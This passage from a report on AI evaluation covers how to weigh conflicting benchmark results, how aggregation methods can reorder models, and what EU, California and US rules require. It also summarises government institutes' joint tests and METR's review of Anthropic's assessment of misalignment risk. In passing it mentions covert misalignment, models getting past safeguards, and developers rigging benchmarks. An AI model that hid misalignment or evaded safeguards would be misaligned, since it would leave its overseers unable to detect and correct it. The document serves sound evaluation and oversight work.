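B looks far better on questions answered from memory, but the error rates don't show how many answers were right. A could have got at most 70% right. If it did, and a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, B is better when it gets more than 70 − 22L percent right. At L = 1, that means more than 48%. When L is above about 3.2, B is better even if it gets no answers right. A buyer who has only the two error rates should ask what share of answers each model got right, unless a wrong answer does much more harm than a right one does good.

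Many question-answering products also look up documents. If a share w of the questions come with one, and the summary error rates apply to those answers, the overall error rates are

A: 4w + 30(1 − w)

B: 10w + 8(1 − w)

Models A and B are equal at w = 0.79. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, A is the better choice for a service that nearly always finds a relevant document, and B is better for one that often has to rely on the model's memory.

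Choosing between A and B requires an estimate of the chatbot's traffic. Suppose that out of a million messages, 1,000 are harmful requests, 10,000 are harmless requests that look harmful, and 200,000 are factual questions that the model answers from memory. A would give 10 fewer harmful answers than B (20 instead of 30), but it would also refuse 900 more harmless requests and give 44,000 more wrong answers. If a wrong answer is as bad as a needless refusal, A is the better choice only if a harmful answer is worse than 4,490 needless refusals (44,900 / 10). If a wrong answer is a tenth as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold falls to 530, and if wrong answers don't matter, it falls to 90.

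The gap between 2% and 3% may be due to chance. On a test with 500 harmful requests, the margin of error on that gap would be about 1.9 points, treating the scores as separate measurements. Bringing it down to one point would take about 1,900 requests.

Some harmful answers, such as working instructions for a weapon, could well be thousands of times worse than a refusal. A company worried about those shouldn't accept 20 per million messages either, and would need further safeguards around both models. It would also need separate rates for severe and minor harms, which most tests don't provide. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. They also calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose in use, after accounting for real-world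 frequency.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) expresses this kind of weight in dollars. It defines the price of an error as what an organization would pay to avoid one, and prices delays and unanswered questions similarly. The best model is the one with the lowest expected total cost. On difficult mathematics questions, models that reason before answering were the better choice once an error cost more than one cent. When each minute of waiting cost $10, that threshold rose to $10 per error.

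Estimating the prices is the hard part. For a wrong medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson calculate $333 from malpractice payouts, though they also describe the figure as about $1,000. Both figures cover only what the hospital pays, not the harm to patients who never sue. When the true price is uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson suggest working out which model is best at each of a range of prices. Often the same model is best across most of the range, in which case a rough estimate is enough.

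### Whether to combine the scores

Many published rankings combine several tests into a single score that isn't tailored to any particular product. For models A and B, the usual methods give different results. B looks twice as good when the four failure rates are averaged, at 6% against 12% for A. Their average ranks are equal, because each model wins on two tests. A partial order places one model above another only if it's at least as good on every test and better on at least one, so it leaves A and B unranked. None of these results would lead the owner of the summarizer to choose A.

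*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes averaging as an "unspoken utilitarian" principle. It treats a point on any test as worth the same as a point on any other, although the points may measure very different things. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) shows that when scores are averaged, trivial changes to one test can change the overall order. If one model scores 90 and 60 on two tests and a rival scores 70 and 75, the first model leads by 75 to 72.5. Replacing half the questions on the first test with true-or-false questions whose answers are random would change the scores on that test to about 70 and 60, because both models would get about half of the new questions right. Each test would still rank the models in the same order, but the rival would now lead by about 67.5 to 65.

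The choice of weights can also change which model ranks first. *BenchScope* (2026) compared equal weights with 10,000 sets of random weights for 4,576 models on six ability tests. The random weights produced a different leader 38% of the time, or 12% when they were kept close to equal. The choice of tests affected the ranking even more than the weights did. The leader under equal weights came 441st on the mathematics test, so the overall ranking would have been a poor guide for a buyer who wanted a model for mathematics.

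A good defense of averages is that the parts of a useful score needn't agree with one another. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five separate signs. The calculation for the chatbot also combined several failure rates. It weighted them by the traffic and the cost of each failure, so another company could substitute its own weights. An unweighted average of whatever tests are available has no such justification.

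### How adding a model changes average ranks

Average ranks avoid the problem of different scales, but they have a stranger weakness. Suppose models P and Q take five tests. P beats Q on three and Q beats P on two. An evaluator then adds model R:

| | P and Q only | With R |
|---|---|---|
| Order on tests 1, 2 and 3 | P, Q | P, Q, R |
| Order on tests 4 and 5 | Q, P | Q, R, P |
| P's average rank | 1.4 | 1.8 |
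| Q's average rank | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Adding R moves Q ahead of P, even though the answers and scores of P and Q haven't changed. R comes last overall, but it places between Q and P on tests 4 and 5, so P drops a place on those tests while Q stays first. Ranking models by the share of comparisons they win has the same weakness.

In real results, adding a model to a ranking can reverse the order of two others. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models on history questions by their average rank for accuracy, speed and length of answer. Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, put GPT-3.5 ahead. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude dropped a place for speed. The paper found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects in MMLU.

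Comparing two models by majority vote across tests avoids the problem, since only their own results count. P beats Q by three tests to two, whatever other models are present. But with three or more models, majority votes can form a cycle. On logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

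No method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting from 1950, considers rules that turn any set of rankings of three or more candidates into one consistent order. It proves that no such rule can meet three conditions together:

- If every voter prefers P to Q, the combined order does too.
- The order of P and Q depends only on how the voters order those two.
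- No single voter always decides the result.

Combining several tests into one ranking is like holding an election, with the tests as voters and the models as candidates. In 18 existing multi-task benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the final ranking.

The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, and real ones are often more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues looked for cases in which the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure has one best model and its rankings fall steadily on either side. In those cases, majority votes don't produce cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The
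condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tried. An evaluator can check for it before publishing a ranking.

Developers can also exploit how a benchmark combines results from its datasets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyzes what happens when a developer deliberately trains on some of those datasets. If ranking higher on one dataset can never lower a model's combined rank, the developer's best strategy is to make the model rank first on every targeted dataset.

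### Latent scores and partial orders

Latent-ability scores give more weight to items that separate the models well, but they don't determine how much a needless refusal should matter compared with a harmful answer. A single ability also describes some combinations of tests poorly. Desai and colleagues found that using separate abilities instead of one improved predictions about three times as much for a refusal test paired with an over-refusal test as for two refusal tests.

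Rankings based on users' votes have a similar problem when they reduce everyone's preferences to one quality score. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a top group of models so that no large share of users would prefer some excluded model to every model in it. If 70% of users want a cautious assistant and 30% want a permissive one, an ordinary ranking might fill its top five places with cautious models. Under the proposed rule, a permissive model that the 30% all preferred could get a place if the top group included enough models.

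A partial order avoids choosing weights. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) uses partial orders to compare optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, and lets some pairs remain incomparable. But adding tests quickly leaves most pairs of models unranked. With four unrelated tests and no ties, one model would beat the other on every test in only one pair in eight, and with eight tests, in fewer than one pair in a hundred.

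A partial order is therefore most useful for shortening a list of models. A model that fails more often than A on all four measures can be ruled out for any product, as long as the differences are larger than chance would explain and the model is no cheaper than A. Choosing between A and B still requires someone to decide how bad each kind of failure is.

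## What policymakers and buyers can do with conflicting results

A company can choose between two models by deciding how much each kind of failure would harm it. A regulator has a harder job, because one rule has to cover many products and developers have a reason to pick whichever test makes their model look best. As of late 2026, the main rules on evaluations require some developers to test their models but mostly let them choose the tests.

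### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55* requires these developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but doesn't name a protocol. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026.

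A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility. It also requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for a qualified one and found none.

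California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of those assessments, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

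In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). The draft describes its practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The comment period closed on March 31. NIST (2026) then took comments on another evaluation framework, TEVV-Athlon, until October 6.

A developer could comply with each of these and still choose a favorable test:

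| Rule | A favorable way to comply | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Use a well-known test on which the model does well | An outdated test may not be "state of the art", and the developer must also test against attacks |
| EU code of practice | Use a reproducible test with a lenient judge | The result must carry over to real use, and outside evaluators may find something different |
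| SB 53 | Write a framework around tests that the model will probably pass | The developer must publish the framework and results, and justify material changes to the framework |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Follow the guide on a convenient test, or ignore it | Nothing, unless a buyer writes the guide into a contract |

Choosing among tests can create a lead where none exists. Suppose two models are equally safe, and the developer of one runs 20 independent tests on both. On each test, its model has a 2.5% chance of finishing ahead by more than the margin of error. The chance that this happens at least once is

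1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40%

The developer could publish only that test, and every figure in the announcement would be true. None of the four rules clearly requires it to tell the public about the other 19.

The two laws also offer little help to a buyer comparing ordinary hallucination or over-refusal rates. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not address errors such as a chatbot inventing a drug dose for one patient, even though they are a serious problem for a hospital.

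### What happened when several institutes tested the same model

Government AI institutes have tested models together three times, mainly to find out why their results differ. In a pilot in late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by more than five points, although all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The institutes then shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, almost the same as the US score of 96.4%. The UK score was 94.8%, and its remaining gap with the US is about as large as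 the margin of error.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts:

| Institute | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| US | No worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four worked examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| UK | No worked examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |

Changing the prompt raised the same model's score by more than nine points. If the US institute had tested one model and the UK institute another, a model several points worse could have scored higher.

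The next exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The language model used as a judge disagreed with the human labels on less than 5% of answers in four of the languages, but on 10.6% in Mandarin, 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. The Japanese figure is larger than the average gap between the two models, so the judge could have reversed their order in Japanese if most of its mistakes had favored the lower-rated model.

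The most common cause of disagreement between the judge and the human labeler was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needs and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human labeler thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

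A translated test may also stop measuring what it did in English. Canada's institute translated prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong, but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts no longer described any misuse. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite, so a program that searches for a phrase like "I can't help" would probably miss many refusals.

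The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two judge models disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of the agents' runs, and the judges were more lenient than people in most languages. The true disagreement may be higher, because the labelers could see the judges' verdicts, as *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) notes. In a separate set of hacking tasks, one model's accuracy fell as the sampling temperature rose while the other's barely changed, so the gap between them depended on the temperature. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published joint exercise after this one, in which the United States did not take part.

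In July 2026 the institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed their guide to automated evaluation. It asks evaluators to check judges against human labels, keep full logs of the answers and judgments, and record the model version, provider, code and settings. It also asks evaluators who adjust prompts to set aside some items, typically 20% to 30%, and use them only for the final score. This would prevent an evaluator from trying many prompts and reporting the one that happened to suit the test.

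The guide doesn't set a common prompt, temperature, judge or pass mark. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it excludes tests of refusal, attacks on safeguards, agents and a model's tendency to misbehave, which make up most of the safety tests that disagree. Two institutes could therefore follow the guide carefully and still publish opposite safety rankings.

### Agreeing on a verdict but not on the evidence

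Two evaluators can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (aims or behavior the developer didn't intend) as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

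Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the verdict by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. METR's agreement depends mostly on the first claim.

This difference will matter when a more capable model arrives. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is capable of causing one, is misaligned, and gets past the safeguards. The numbers below are invented and are not estimates by Anthropic or METR. Each is the probability of one condition, given the ones before it.

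| | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1, current model | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Assessor 2, current model | 1% | 30% | 60% | 0.2% |
| Assessor 1, next model | 80% | 5% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Assessor 2, next model | 80% | 30% | 60% | 14.4% |

Both assessors would call the current model's risk low. Once they both think the next model could probably cause a catastrophe, their risk estimates differ by a factor of 18. An official who had recorded only the two low ratings would not have expected this gap.

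METR's agreement is also weaker support than a second test would be. Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was a second opinion on the same evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change any conclusions.

METR has judged a report's conclusion separately from its evidence in other reviews too. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. In November, with much more access to internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.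 Officials who commission a review should ask both whether the conclusion is probably right and whether the evidence would have revealed an error.

### One compulsory test

If a regulator made every developer take the same test, with the same judge and scoring rule, the results would be easy to compare and check. But developers would also have a single target, and Yu and colleagues warn that fixed metrics encourage gaming. If the test contained only harmful requests, for example, the easiest way to improve a model's score would be to make it refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

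Keeping test items secret makes it harder for developers to train models on them. NIST launched a program in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. A developer could still train its model on similar tasks, but that is less of a problem if the test's tasks are close to real use.

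The bigger objection to a single compulsory test is that it would cover too little. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of 210 safety benchmarks test only for known types of risk, using prepared triggers such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. A compulsory test would probably have the same limitation, and updating it as models improved could take years. It makes more sense as a minimum standard for one well-defined failure than as a measure of overall safety.

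### Several tests and a rule fixed in advance

A regulator or buyer can instead choose several tests and decide how to combine them before anyone sees the results. Developers then can't pick the most flattering test, and gaming all of them is harder than gaming one. The network's guide describes this kind of advance commitment, known as preregistration, as best practice. The plan should also cover details such as how to score unusable answers.

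Averaging scores across tests can hide a serious weakness on one of them. Requiring a pass on every test avoids this, but rejects more good models by chance. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% chance of passing them all. Allowing retests would reduce these rejections, as long as the plan specifies how many are allowed.

Running more tests also takes more resources, mostly people's time. If two people label 200 answers for each of six tests, they need about 120 hours in total. A small buyer would do better with two tests that resemble its own work.

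### Thresholds in place of rankings

Policymakers and buyers often don't need to know which model is best. A company may only need a model that makes unsupported statements in fewer than 2% of its summaries. If two tests rank models A and B in opposite orders but both models meet that limit on each test, the company can choose on price.

A threshold needs a rule for uncertain results. On 500 summaries, a model with a true error rate of exactly 2% would produce 10 bad ones on average, but chance could easily make it 7 or 13. At the usual 95% confidence, the test supports these conclusions:

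| Bad summaries out of 500 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The true rate is below 2% |
| 5 to 15 | The test doesn't settle it |
| 16 or more | The true rate is above 2% |

A developer would want its model to pass unless the test proves that it exceeds the error limit. A cautious buyer would want it to pass only if the test proves that it meets the limit. A model with 9 bad summaries passes under the developer's rule and fails under the buyer's, so the contract has to state which rule applies.

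For rare and severe harms, the required number of trials becomes very large. If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the highest failure rate that is still plausible is about

3 / n

because a model with that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through all n trials without failing. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts therefore takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Developers who want to rule out rarer failures need other evidence, such as safeguards that would limit the damage.

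Whether a model meets a threshold still depends on the judge. With a limit of 20% harmful answers on HarmBench, DeepSeek V3 would have passed under some wordings of the judge's instructions and failed under others. A threshold therefore has to specify the items, settings and judge as well as the number. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold suggest that someone other than the developer should decide when a model has crossed it.

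### Disclosing the settings and the judge

Disclosure is the easiest of these remedies, since a careful evaluator already has the records. Evaluators should publish at least the model version, settings, scoring rule, judge and its full instructions, and the result on each item. Readers can then apply a different penalty for wrong answers or calculate a paired margin of error. The judge's details matter as much as the prompts, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell got very different unsafe rates from identical answers.

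Publishing everything would also cause problems, because developers could train on the items and some harmful answers are dangerous to publish. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and information that would threaten security. An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by publishing results under item numbers and showing the items themselves to a reviewer who agrees to keep them private.

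Secrecy about the method is much harder to justify. The White House said on August 3, 2026 that it had finalized a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it hadn't released the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Without them, outsiders can't tell how much a good result under the framework would mean.

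Disclosure doesn't stop anyone from choosing a favorable test. It makes the choice visible, but somebody still has to read the records.

### Independent reruns

A rerun can catch mistakes that disclosure would miss. Singapore's institute had no reason to favor a low score on GSM8K, and without the other two institutes its six-point error might have gone uncorrected. A full rerun isn't always necessary, because a random sample of 50 items will usually expose an error that affects at least 6% of all items.

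Limited access to unreleased models is the main obstacle. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. The institute later published results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so it still had access, but that access depends on the companies' consent. Anyone can rerun a test on a model already on sale, but by then a warning is too late to affect the release.

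Who pays for an evaluation can also affect its result. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that safety claims about AI depend on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose. It proposes an organization that would accredit and fund evaluators. An assessor who doesn't need the developer's next contract has less reason to be lenient, but independent tests can still be flawed. In the institutes' own hacking tests, the agents ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

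For an ordinary purchase, disclosure and a threshold tested on the buyer's own prompts are probably enough. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model that could help someone build a weapon should also require a test plan fixed in advance and an independent rerun, because the harm from a mistake would far outweigh the burden of testing.

### Questions for anyone who presents a ranking

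1. What decision is this ranking meant to support, and may we read 20 randomly chosen items?
2. How many tests did you run, and did you choose this one before you saw the results?
3. Which version of each model did you test, on what date, and with what instructions, settings and safeguards?
4. What does each percentage count, and what happened to abstentions and unusable answers?
5. How many attempts did the model or the attacker get?
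6. What is the margin of error on the difference between the two models we are considering?
7. Who or what judged the answers, and how often did people disagree with the judge on each of those two models?
8. Does the order change if you use another reasonable judge, prompt or penalty for wrong answers?
9. Which risks does the test leave out? (Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks specify this.)
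10. Who paid for the test, who could have stopped you from publishing it, and can someone else run it again?
11. If the less safe model were really the one you ranked first, what in your results would have revealed it?
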